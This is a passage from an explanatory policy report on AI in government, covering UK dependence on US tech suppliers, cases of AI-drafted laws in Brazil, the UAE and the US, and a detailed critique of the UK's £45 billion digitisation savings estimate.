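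A Downing Street spokesperson told Dunn that Britain should develop as much of its own capability as it can, but that "You can't seal your borders off" and the country needed a stronger partnership with the US on AI. They added that whether AI gets developed is "not really in our hands". That is largely true, but it doesn't answer Dunn's objection, because the government can decide which models officials use to write briefings, and for which subjects, although it can't decide what OpenAI builds.

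### The committee's report and the government's response

In June 2026, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the public sector relied on a few large technology companies, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable" with this. It called dependence on overseas providers a weakness that adversaries could exploit. Plans for digital government could end up "at the mercy" of foreign actors, according to UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026).

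Lock-in means that a customer can't easily leave a supplier, usually because moving its data and retraining its staff would cost too much. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reports the committee's example of HMRC, which awarded AWS a ten-year, £472 million contract in March 2026 after no other company bid. The committee also worried about the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law that lets US authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad.

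The report called for GDS to produce a strategy to end lock-in, with targets for using more suppliers, and for public bodies to put open-source software first. It also said the government should define "technology sovereignty". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, ministers had so far declined to do this or to list the capabilities Britain needs to control, citing national security. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026) notes that the report also suggested reserving a growing share of AI spending outside defence for British companies.

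The recommendation that drew the most attention was to end Palantir's contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform by using a break clause in February 2027. The contract matters for patients' data but has little to do with what officials write. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy government chief information officer, argued that Microsoft was the bigger problem because of its hold on government IT (*Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government’s real tech problem*). For drafting, he is surely right, since many civil servants write in Word and have Copilot as their approved chatbot.

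In its October response, the government agreed to develop a strategy on lock-in, which it said would strengthen internal capacity and make more use of open standards, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). It neither promised to use the Palantir break clause nor ruled it out. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, welcomed the strategy but asked ministers to do more to reduce dependence on large American companies.

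Open standards would make it easier for a department to replace the model behind its tools, but would not help it find out whether the model had a slant. The recommendations that Computer Weekly lists cover contracts, competition and access to data, but do not include testing how a model writes about politics.

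## AI-drafted law in Brazil, the Emirates and the United States

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. British officials joked in April 2025 that they had been the first to use AI to draft a law, but they were probably mistaken. The unnamed British act could be older than the ordinance only if it dates from ChatGPT's first year.

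### An ordinance about water meters

Ramiro Rosário, a Porto Alegre councillor, wanted to stop the city's water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. He described this to ChatGPT in one sentence, which Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* prints in translation. He named the department and specified whom it could no longer charge, for what and when. He also specified that the law should come from the legislature, not the executive. Only the executive can propose some kinds of bill in Brazil, so Rosário was already applying some legal knowledge. ChatGPT replied in about 15 seconds.

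*AI-Generated Law*, a May 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, says Rosário wanted help with "generating and articulating ideas". The prompt suggests that he already had the main idea, and Singh's *This Brazilian city passes its first-ever law drafted by AI chatbot ChatGPT* (2023) reported that he had not asked the chatbot for one. But the bill also included suggestions from ChatGPT, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). Rosário therefore chose the policy, while ChatGPT supplied the wording and some of the details.

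Several committees approved the bill, the council passed it unanimously and the mayor signed it. It took effect on 23 November 2023, and six days later Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it, according to NDTV's *This City Passed World's First AI-Drafted Law Written By ChatGPT* (2023). Fox News reported him as saying that if he had told his 35 colleagues earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, at first called it a "dangerous precedent".

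The unanimous vote is weak evidence that ChatGPT drafted the ordinance well. According to To Vima, Rosário picked a boring subject because he expected it to pass easily. Councillors may not read a bill like that closely, and these councillors had no reason to look for the mistakes chatbots tend to make. But the subject was simple enough that any of them could have noticed a serious error.

Schneier on Security approved of how Rosário had used ChatGPT but thought he should have disclosed it before the vote. Rosário's explanation supports this, because it shows he knew his colleagues would have considered the information important. Had they known, they could have asked him which details came from the model and whether he had checked them. He did eventually identify the law, the model and the prompt, but nobody has identified any of these for the British act.

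### The Emirates' Regulatory Intelligence Office

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plan that amused the British officials was much more ambitious. On 14 April 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced a system that would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones. A new cabinet unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, would run it. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) explains that the government planned to combine its laws with court judgments and data on public services to track each law's effects on society. The AI would then suggest changes.

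Rosário told ChatGPT what his law should do, but the Emirati system might also suggest what to change. If the courts kept hearing disputes over the same definition, for example, it could propose a new one. Officials would then have to judge both whether the definition was causing the disputes and whether the new wording was sound.

The government expected the system to speed up legislation by up to 70%. Telecom Review reports that this covers the time needed for research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. A law that now takes ten months would therefore take three at best. Faster drafting alone is unlikely to achieve that. If research and drafting take four of the ten months, and discussion and approval take the other six, the law would still take six months even if AI did all the research and drafting instantly. To reach three, decision-makers would also have to halve the time they take.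 Schneier on Security similarly argues that drafting rarely holds up a law, even when a small group of rulers makes the decisions.

The UAE government has since done some of the preparation. In May 2025 officials presented the system to more than 120 federal and local government leaders, according to *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). The government has also produced a white paper with principles for the system, including human oversight and transparency. One principle, Pinsent Masons reported, puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law", which is a welcome change of emphasis from the 70% target.

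In the white paper, the government said it had the "foundations" to redesign how it makes laws. The office, the briefing and the white paper support that description, but they are not evidence that AI has drafted a law now in force or that any law has taken less time to make. To test the 70% figure, the government would have to publish how long similar laws took before and after it introduced the system.

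The principle of human oversight also doesn't specify who would check a suggestion or how easily they could reject it. Schneier on Security treats mistakes as a smaller danger than what rulers could do with a system that works well. AI could write separate rules for thousands of special cases. Some of these could be loopholes for favoured groups, which few readers would notice and which the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation". AI can also help people find loopholes, as the Estonian who discovered the online casinos' tax break showed, but this is useful only if people can see the text and object to it. They have less power to object in the UAE, where voters do not directly elect the people who make the laws.

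The US state of Ohio had already begun using AI to review its large body of administrative rules in 2020. Jon Husted, then the state's lieutenant governor, credited the project with removing 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. Husted was judging his own government's project, and the number of words removed does not show whether the rules were unnecessary.

### Transport rules written with Gemini

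In December 2025, more than 100 US Department of Transportation staff watched a demonstration of how Google's Gemini could help them write regulations. ProPublica revealed the plan the following month, using department records and interviews with six staff members.

A federal agency normally begins making a rule by publishing a notice of proposed rulemaking. The notice contains the proposed legal text and a preamble, which explains why the agency wants the rule. The public can then comment, and the agency has to consider the comments before it issues a final rule. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews important rules. The process can take years. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for the White House in 30 days. He said it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft out of Gemini.

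Zerzan told colleagues "We want good enough", according to notes of a meeting in January 2026, and added that the department was "flooding the zone". The presenter in December had estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule. To demonstrate, he asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords. Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one member of staff recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the binding rules.

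The presenter expected staff to catch any hallucinations. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. It would have had fewer people to check drafts that arrived much faster. Missed mistakes could be dangerous because the department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

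A staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. Like the New Statesman's claim about an act, this comes from an unnamed official and concerns a text that outsiders can't identify. But a proposed rule, unlike an act, binds nobody, and the public can normally comment on it before it takes effect.

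It is unclear how far the plan has spread. Zerzan called his department the "point of the spear", but four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plan to use AI in rulemaking elsewhere, and one thought his claim was mostly marketing. However, the US Treasury has reported an AI tool that can draft regulatory documents and find regulations to repeal, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

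### How a court could strike down a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets federal courts set aside a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that a judge could do this if an agency did not follow the required procedures. The act actually treats a missing procedure and bad reasoning as separate grounds, and using AI could lead an agency to fail on either. An agency breaks the procedure if it doesn't invite comments when it has to, however good its rule is, and it acts arbitrarily if it invites them but gives no sensible reason for its decision.

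The leading case on agency reasoning involved the same department. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the department's decision to scrap a rule that would have required automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars. The department doubted that the belts would do much good, but it had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The court expected an agency to look at the relevant evidence and explain how it supported the decision.

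This makes the preamble much more important than the presenter suggested when, as one member of staff recalled, he called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". Suppose an American agency requires a licence for anyone who sells hot food on 14 or more days a year, and a traders' group proposes 21 days instead. The agency has to explain why it chose 14 and respond to any serious argument for 21. An LLM could write a fluent paragraph about food safety that does neither, or support the choice of 14 with a study that does not exist. The agency could not easily fix this later, because courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when making it. The agency might have to start again and lose the time it had saved by producing a draft in 30 days.

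Using AI does not in itself make a rule arbitrary. If officials work out the reasons, check the evidence and answer the comments, a court has little reason to object to a model's help with the wording. A model could make a rule legally safer by listing the comments that officials had not answered in a draft. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try these tools, but with a lot of scepticism. By July 2026, concern was growing that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend, according to *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026).

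British courts can quash regulations too, including irrational ones. But ministers have no general duty to give reasons for a regulation, so a poor explanation from a chatbot would be harder to challenge than in the US. The courts cannot quash an act of Parliament, and even if they declare one incompatible with human rights, it stays in force until Parliament changes it.

### Bills in the US House of Representatives

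Congress does not have to justify its laws the way an agency has to justify a rule. American courts can strike down an act for being unconstitutional, but not merely for being badly reasoned. The main legal check on the wording of a House bill therefore comes before the vote, from the Office of the Legislative Counsel, which does for all House members roughly what the OPC does for the British government.

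Congressional staff and outside groups now send the office bills they drafted with Claude and ChatGPT. Stan, summarising a Politico investigation from August 2026, reported that the office spends more time fixing such bills than it would take to write them from scratch. That claim comes from one unnamed person who had advised the office on the technology. The office has not published any measurements.

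A finished-looking bill may still make more work for a lawyer than a plain description. The lawyer has to work out what the client wanted, what the text would do and how the two differ. A lawyer who starts from a plain description doesn't have to work out what an existing text would do, and can ask about anything missing. British departments normally send the OPC instructions in prose, which avoids much of this problem as long as officials don't start sending it clauses from a chatbot instead.

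The errors Stan describes are small but can have serious consequences, and people make them too. According to Schneier on Security, one error in the 900-page Affordable Care Act nearly brought down the US health reforms, until the Supreme Court excused it in 2015. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that House staff say chatbots occasionally invent bills. An amendment to an invented bill is easy to reject once someone has checked that the bill doesn't exist.

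The most public mistake was in the summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill, filed in the summer of 2026 by the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida. The summary began with a garbled line that included a time and the words "Claude responded", because a member of staff had pasted in the chatbot's answer without tidying it up. Luna was unembarrassed and said that most staff use AI. The incident shows that nobody read the first line carefully before filing, but it does not show who wrote the amendment. Another Republican aide told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that he writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot.

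House guidance allows AI to help write a bill but not to finalise it. Staff who break the rules on AI could in theory lose access to the tools, lose their jobs or even go to prison, but most of those interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reported that no regulations limit the use of AI to write laws. That claim is too strong if "regulations" includes the House's internal guidance, but it is a fair description of what happens in practice.

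### Whether AI caused the extra work

The office received 5,623 requests for legislation in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, according to its head's testimony to a House committee, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025). This was 72% more than the 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. The number of bills introduced rose by only 39%, from 1,259 to 1,744.

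A reader could easily take the 72% as the effect of chatbots, but Burke did not attribute it to AI. He presented it as part of a longer trend, and the trend is older than ChatGPT:

| Congress | Years | Bills introduced in the House | Change from the previous Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114th | 2015–16 | 6,536 | – |
| 115th | 2017–18 | 7,401 | +13% |
| 116th | 2019–20 | 9,067 | +23% |
| 117th | 2021–22 | 9,709 | +7% |
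| 118th | 2023–24 | 10,564 | +9% |

The biggest rise came before ChatGPT was released. Chatbots may well explain part of the jump in early 2025, since they make it easy to turn an idea into a request. Politics may also have contributed, because the Republicans had just won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

The office has hired more lawyers to cope. When Burke testified in March 2026 it had 78, but 58% of them had served less than ten years, up from 40% in 2018. Burke had said the year before that the experts in each area of law also have to train the newcomers, which slows down both jobs. If AI-drafted bills take longer to fix, they use up the time of the lawyers who are hardest to replace.

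Another of the office's measures, a "formatting only" service set up by April 2025, could make bad drafting harder to notice. It is for people who already have a text and do not want legal advice. The office lays the text out like a bill, but no lawyer reviews what it would do. Burke did not connect this service with AI, and it frees lawyers for clients who want their help. But a bill written by a chatbot could leave the service looking as if the office had drafted it. Monique Priestley, a state legislator in Vermont, told McQue that lobbyists could use AI to write an amendment and give it directly to a committee's chair, and that it might pass without a lawyer ever reading it. She did not know of a case where this had happened.

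Most bad bills do no legal harm because they never pass. Members of the US House introduced more than 10,000 bills in the Congress of 2023–24, but Congress enacted fewer than 300 laws. Bad bills mainly take up lawyers' time, unless a faulty clause ends up in one of the few that pass.

### Disclosure and a proposed ban

Some American legislators have been open about using AI. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced a resolution about AI that ChatGPT had written. It was mostly a demonstration, since it would only have expressed support for Congress's attention to the subject. In 2024 Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative in Arizona, used ChatGPT to help draft part of a bill on political deepfakes, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). The bill became law. This is closer to the New Statesman's story about Britain,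 in which a chatbot also contributed part of a law, but in Arizona the public knows which law it was and who used the chatbot.

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce an amendment to the state's constitution on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Under the amendment, legislators could still use AI for research, summaries and help with drafting, but a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgment in making it. Two-thirds of each chamber would have to approve the change before it went to voters for their approval.

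Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that AI had made the decision. Rosário's ordinance shows that this could be difficult. He chose the policy, ChatGPT added suggestions and 36 councillors approved the result. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned that a law against using AI would have to be precise about who may not use it and for what. Without records of how legislators used a model, opponents of a law could claim that AI had written it, and its supporters might be unable to prove otherwise. In Britain, an act is valid whoever wrote it, so missing records do not threaten the law itself, though they make it hard to hold anyone responsible.

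| Case | Disclosure | Human check | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre | Councillor named the law and the model, but only after it took effect | Committees, full council and mayor, none of whom knew about ChatGPT | Binding city ordinance |
| United Arab Emirates | Government announced the system in advance | Human oversight is a stated principle; who does the checking is unclear | Laws would bind once enacted; no AI-drafted law identified |
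| US Department of Transportation | Journalists revealed the plan; the aviation rule is unnamed | Staff would correct drafts; White House review and public comment normally follow | None until a rule is final; courts can then set it aside |
| US House of Representatives | Up to each office; Luna's case came out by accident | Legislative lawyers, unless the client asks only for formatting | None unless the bill becomes law |
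| Britain | Unnamed officials told a journalist; ministers confirm that AI assists drafting but name no act | Ministers say a lead human drafter is responsible; who checked the reported passage is unknown | Fully binding if in an act; courts can quash regulations but not acts |

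## The estimate of £45 billion a year

British ministers have mostly promoted AI in government as a way to save money, and from January 2025 they cited a figure of £45 billion a year. It comes from DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025), a rapid study of public sector technology commissioned by Peter Kyle. The review estimated that "full potential digitisation" of public services would bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4–7% of public spending.

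Digitisation covers much more than LLMs. When the review came out, 47% of central government services could not be accessed digitally. Each day, HMRC took about 100,000 phone calls and the vehicle licensing agency processed 45,000 letters. Some online services also rely on manual work. People can apply for Pension Credit online, but caseworkers then retype the information into several old systems. An AI tool could do the retyping, but so could ordinary software that connected the systems.

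At the launch, Kyle called the £45 billion a "jackpot for the public sector if we get technology adoption right", according to Civil Service World's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*. He meant technology in general, but Dunn's New Statesman article presents the jackpot as coming from AI. Ministers also blurred the difference. When an MP asked how AI would affect public spending, Kanishka Narayan replied with the £45 billion estimate for full digitisation, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows. DSIT has never said how much of the total depends on AI.

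The Tony Blair Institute's earlier estimate of £37 billion a year, which Dunn also cited, was for savings from AI. In *The economic case for reimagining the state*, the institute argues for digital ID alongside AI in government. It expects digital ID to bring the Exchequer about £2 billion a year, partly by reducing benefit fraud and collecting tax more efficiently. The £45 billion and £37 billion estimates may therefore cover different changes, and their similar size is not good evidence that either is right.

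### The three parts

In March 2025 Lord Agnew, a former Cabinet Office minister, asked how DSIT had arrived at the figure. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a DSIT minister, replied on 1 April, dividing the figure into three parts (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025).

| Source of the benefit | Estimate a year | What it would mean in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Automating routine tasks | £36 billion | Caseworkers stop retyping Pension Credit applications |
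| Moving services online | £4 billion | HMRC takes fewer phone calls |
| Reducing fraud and error | £6 billion | Automatic checks catch false or mistaken claims |

The parts add up to £46 billion, presumably because DSIT rounded them. Almost four-fifths of the total is the time that public servants spend on routine work.

Governments have long promised the £4 billion part. In 2012 ministers expected to save £1.7 billion to £1.8 billion a year by moving services online, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government digital strategy*. Nearly half of central government services still had no digital route 12 years later, so many of those savings must have come late or not at all. The newer estimate doesn't itself prove that they never came, because it covers the whole public sector and prices have risen since 2012.

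### How DSIT calculated it

Baroness Jones wrote that DSIT had scaled up an analysis of the civil service to the wider public sector and added case studies. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, gave more detail in a letter to Chi Onwurah, whose committee published it as *Correspondence from Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* (2025). Clark said the original analysis covered central government, the NHS and the police, according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. The Central Digital and Data Office, now part of GDS, carried out that analysis.

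The two ministers' descriptions do not match, since nurses and police officers are not civil servants. The public sector employs about six million people, and only around half a million of them are civil servants. If DSIT analysed only the civil service, it extrapolated to more than 90% of the workforce, but it extrapolated to far fewer people if it also analysed the NHS, which employs about two million.

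Scaling up works only if the remaining jobs resemble the ones DSIT studied. A benefits caseworker spends much of the day on forms and records, while a teaching assistant spends most of it with children. Software might be able to do a quarter of the caseworker's job but very little of the teaching assistant's. DSIT may have used its case studies to correct for this, but it has not published those studies.

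The estimate also depends on how much work DSIT thought a machine could take over. It told the committee it had assumed that "100 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of non-routine tasks" could be automated, according to the technology site Fudzilla. If r is the share of work that is routine, then

share of work automated = r + 0.1 × (1 − r)

The result is 28% (20% + 8%) if 20% of the work is routine, and 37% (30% + 7%) if 30% is routine. It therefore depends mainly on which tasks DSIT called routine. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in October 2025 that he did not know what a routine task was, and was not sure the government knew either.

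Replying to letters could count as routine because officials do it every day, but if a letter mentions that its writer has stopped eating to pay a bill, someone has to notice and act. Automating every routine task therefore requires either software that can recognise such exceptions or a person who still looks at each letter, which reduces the time saved. However, models have improved a great deal since DSIT's analysis, so 10% may now be too low an estimate of the non-routine work they could do.

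Clark also wrote that AI could reduce "baseline spend" by 31%. This can't mean all public spending, because 31% of that would be more than £300 billion. The formula gives 31% if about 23% of the work is routine. That may be where the number came from, but DSIT has not said so.

In her letter Clark described the £36 billion for routine tasks as the conservative end of a range that went up to £72 billion. This probably explains the 4–7% in the review. Adding the other two parts gives totals of £46 billion and £82 billion:

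£46 billion ÷ £1,160 billion = 4%

£82 billion ÷ £1,160 billion = 7%

Public spending was about £1,160 billion a year at the time, so the percentages match the whole range, while the review's "over £45 billion" is only its lower end. Yet in June 2025 Clark told Parliament that the work had identified "up to £45 billion", according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2025). The figure had changed from a minimum to a maximum within five months, and DSIT announced no new analysis to explain this.

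### No date, no cost and no cash figure

DSIT set no date for reaching £45 billion. Clark's letter said only that the benefits would come "over the long term". A saving in 2030 is worth much more to a chancellor than one in 2045, and without a date nobody can tell whether the savings are late.

The estimate also leaves out the cost of adopting AI. Baroness Jones said that the benefits would require "substantial, bespoke investment", and that DSIT was still trying to work out how much the largest opportunities would need. According to Parallel Parliament, the Treasury confirmed in July 2025 that it had not centrally assessed what adopting AI would cost and save in each public service.

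The review does contain enough to suggest that the cost would be large. The public sector spent about £26 billion on technology in 2023, equal to 5.9% of its day-to-day budgets, while comparable organisations spent an average of 8%. Matching them would have cost:

£26 billion × 8 ÷ 5.9 = £35 billion, or about £9 billion more a year

That amount would use up a fifth of the £45 billion. DSIT never said that full digitisation would cost this much, and the true cost could be higher or lower. Some of the money would go on projects that fail. Only 9% of the government's major technology programmes were rated green, the rating for programmes that are highly likely to succeed.

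The third omission is the share of the £45 billion that is cashable. A cashable saving reduces spending, while other savings free up staff time for different work. Suppose 17 council officers handle licences for hot food stalls, and a chatbot saves each of them 26 minutes a day. Together they save about seven and a half hours a day, or one full-time job. If one officer retires and the council does not replace them, it saves a salary. If all 17 stay and inspect more stalls, the public gets a better service but the council spends as much as before.

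Baroness Jones expected "a sizable proportion" of the £45 billion to be cashable. The £6 billion from fraud and error is the likeliest candidate, because a false claim that the government doesn't pay leaves money in its account. The £36 billion from routine tasks is harder to turn into cash. Assume that an average public sector worker costs £50,000 a year, including pension and national insurance. Saving £36 billion entirely by cutting jobs would then mean:

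£36 billion ÷ £50,000 = 720,000 jobs

That is more than the entire civil service, and no minister has proposed anything like it. Davies made a similar point to MPs, saying that because most public money goes on salaries and infrastructure, saving £45 billion in cash would require large cuts to one or the other. He thought it more achievable to get £45 billion worth of better services from existing budgets.

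In late April 2025 DSIT received another written question requesting all the missing information, including a breakdown by department, the cashable share and the investment required. Baroness Jones gave none of it in her answer of 14 May, according to Parallel Parliament. She wrote that details were already in the review, and that the estimate was meant to "highlight the value at stake". The review gives the total and describes the three kinds of benefit, but it does not explain the calculation, as Davies later complained.

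Six weeks earlier she had promised that DSIT would publish a more detailed methodology online "in due course". Clark had also written that GDS was strengthening the method with academics and intended to publish peer-reviewed findings. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have been published, and Clark's letter remains the fullest official explanation.

### How little legal drafting could save

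Drafting laws could contribute almost nothing to a sum this large. The OPC has about 50 people. If each costs an assumed £200,000 a year, including overheads, the whole office costs:

50 × £200,000 = £10 million

£10 million ÷ £45 billion = 0.02%

The government would save that much only if an LLM replaced every one of them at no cost. Departmental lawyers draft most statutory instruments, so their cost should count too. Suppose 2,000 of these lawyers each cost £100,000 a year and spent all their time drafting, though they really spend far less. They would cost £200 million a year, still less than half a percent of the £45 billion.

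Salaries are also a poor measure of what good drafting is worth. The Estonian casino error cost about €24 million a year, roughly twice this estimate for the whole OPC. An LLM that helps a drafter find one such mistake could easily pay for itself. But if drafters have less time to check the text because a model is supposed to have made them faster, an error in a single clause could cancel out the saving. None of the three parts of the £45 billion seems to include either effect.

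### The larger pool of routine documents

Emails, briefings, letters and case notes take up far more staff time than legislation. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, wrote to the Cabinet Office in March 2026 to ask how its "curiously specific" saving of 26 minutes a day would turn into benefits for the public sector (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026). The figure comes from the Copilot trial, in which users estimated their own savings.

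Suppose the 26 minutes were accurate and applied to all half a million civil servants, at an assumed cost of £60,000 each:

500,000 × £60,000 = £30 billion

£30 billion × 26 ÷ 450 minutes in a working day = £1.7 billion

This saving is about 170 times the assumed cost of the OPC, but less than 4% of £45 billion. It is the value of staff time, so it would reduce spending only if departments employed fewer people. Licences would cost about £150 million a year at an assumed £300 each. Clifton-Brown listed other costs that the government would have to subtract, including training, maintenance and cyber security.

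Most of the £36 billion would therefore have to come from outside the civil service. If six million public sector workers cost £50,000 each, the total is £300 billion, and £36 billion is 12% of that. Public sector workers, including surgeons, soldiers and school cooks, would have to save an average of 54 minutes in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. That is about twice what civil servants with office jobs thought Copilot saved them.

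According to Microsoft, the Alan Turing Institute found that AI could support up to 41% of tasks across the public sector. If those tasks take up 41% of working time, AI would need to save about 29% of the time spent on them to reach 12% overall. This makes 12% sound more plausible, but AI can support a task without saving much time. For example, it can suggest three activities to a teacher planning a lesson, and the teacher may still need most of an hour to choose one and adapt it for the class.

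The institute's estimate of the time AI could save on email is far larger than the savings achieved so far. Civil servants spend about 30 minutes a day on emails, and the research suggests AI could cut this by more than 70%, or 21 minutes. In the Department for Business and Trade's small test, Copilot saved 13 seconds per email. At that rate, an official would have to write 97 emails a day to save 21 minutes. Newer tools can probably save more, especially if they answer simple messages without an official writing anything, but the official would still have to trust the replies or spend time reading them.

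Richard Pope, the first product manager of the GOV.UK website, who later worked on Universal Credit, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a government has to redesign what it does, not just digitise it. This is a problem for any estimate that adds up existing tasks. If a chatbot writes a reminder letter in ten seconds instead of ten minutes, the estimate includes a saving of nearly ten minutes. If the department changes the service so that nobody needs reminding, it saves the full ten minutes and the postage without using AI. Pope feared that the government had talked about AI so much that it might overlook simpler improvements. Davies gave similar examples from public sector workers, who often say they would gain most from working wi-fi or a laptop that doesn't take half an hour to start.

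### What the Treasury did with the figure

The Treasury never put the £45 billion into its spending plans. In April 2025 a peer asked whether it had counted towards the Spring Statement or the forecast by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, did not say yes or no. He answered that the figure represented long-term potential and that such judgements were for the OBR, according to Parallel Parliament. But the chancellor had less than £10 billion to spare under her main fiscal rule that spring, and the £45 billion would have greatly increased that margin if the OBR had accepted the estimate.

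The £45 billion estimate was also missing from the Spending Review in June. When an MP asked why, Darren Jones, then chief secretary to the Treasury, called it a "long-term estimate of the potential benefits", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The Spending Review instead required every department to make savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29. Each department published a two-page plan for meeting its share.

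Davies told MPs that the efficiencies in these plans came to about £8 billion or £9 billion, which he considered much more reasonable. That is about a fifth of £45 billion, and only some of it comes from AI. About three-quarters of the plans mention AI, but they are vague about how much individual projects will save. In its plan, for example, the health department proposes to keep more staff and reduce sickness absence but doesn't explain how.

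### From "a guess" to "hype"

Laura Gilbert, who set up i.AI's technical team in 2023, told the committee that the method behind the estimate was "perfectly good" but that the result was "a guess" because such things are hard to measure, Computer Weekly reported. In March 2025 she was still advising DSIT one day a week, so she had no obvious reason to talk down its figures. She also ran a programme on AI for government for the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology.

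She expected some large, easy gains first, from automating work that doesn't depend on old technology. She expected these to be followed by many projects that might each take a year and a half to save 1%, using people who could have been doing other work. She did not think anyone would ever be able to announce that the government had reached £45 billion. If she is right, the government should do the early projects, skip many of the later ones, and not treat the full amount as a target.

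The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was harsher in its report of June 2026, which listed "hype" among four barriers to digital government and gave the "supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving" as its example. It argued that such projections damage the government's credibility, confuse and demoralise civil servants, and lead people to conclude that optimism is rewarded more than honesty or results. The last is a serious risk when departments compete for money, because an official who promises to save £2 million and explains how may lose out to one who promises £200 million without explaining how.

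The government replied in October 2026. UK Parliament's summary of the response does not mention the £45 billion, so it is unclear whether ministers defended it. They said they could not publish annual figures for what each department and public body spends on digital transformation because their financial systems do not allow it, but that they would consider how to improve this "over time". Without those figures, nobody can calculate the net benefit, even if departments measure the benefits perfectly. Onwurah said there was "no shortage of hype" about technology reducing costs, yet ministers could not show where the money was going.

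The Treasury had published some actual results the day before. Departments made £16 billion of efficiencies and savings in 2025–26, according to HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026). About £9.2 billion of this came from efficiencies, which means getting the same or more for the money. The rest came from other reductions in planned spending, such as cancelling a project. Technology and digital transformation, the category that includes automation, accounted for £366 million:

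£366 million ÷ £9.2 billion = 4% of efficiencies

£366 million ÷ £45 billion = 0.8% of the estimate

The £366 million probably understates what technology contributed. The Treasury puts the digital redesign of services in another category, worth £2.6 billion, and about a quarter of the efficiencies have no breakdown, mostly because the NHS reported them as a single sum. The statistics also cover one year, while the £45 billion was a long-term figure for the whole public sector, including councils. But the £366 million is a net figure that departments reported after the event, whereas the £45 billion was a forecast that left out the costs.

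The Treasury checked the departments' numbers, but the National Audit Office did not audit them. The examples are modest. HMRC saved about £26 million by retiring old systems and cutting licence and hosting costs, and the Department for Work and Pensions saved about £24 million by improving its online services so that fewer people needed to phone. The Institute for Government, in *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures*, asked the chancellor to publish as much detail as the previous government had. Large departments will report their efficiencies in their annual accounts from 2026–27, which should show whether the savings from technology grow.

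As of early December 2026, no minister in Burnham's government appears to have repeated or withdrawn the £45 billion estimate. DSIT, which produced it, no longer exists. But Narayan, who quoted it to Parliament in September 2025, became Burnham's minister for AI, so MPs could still ask him whether the government stands by it.
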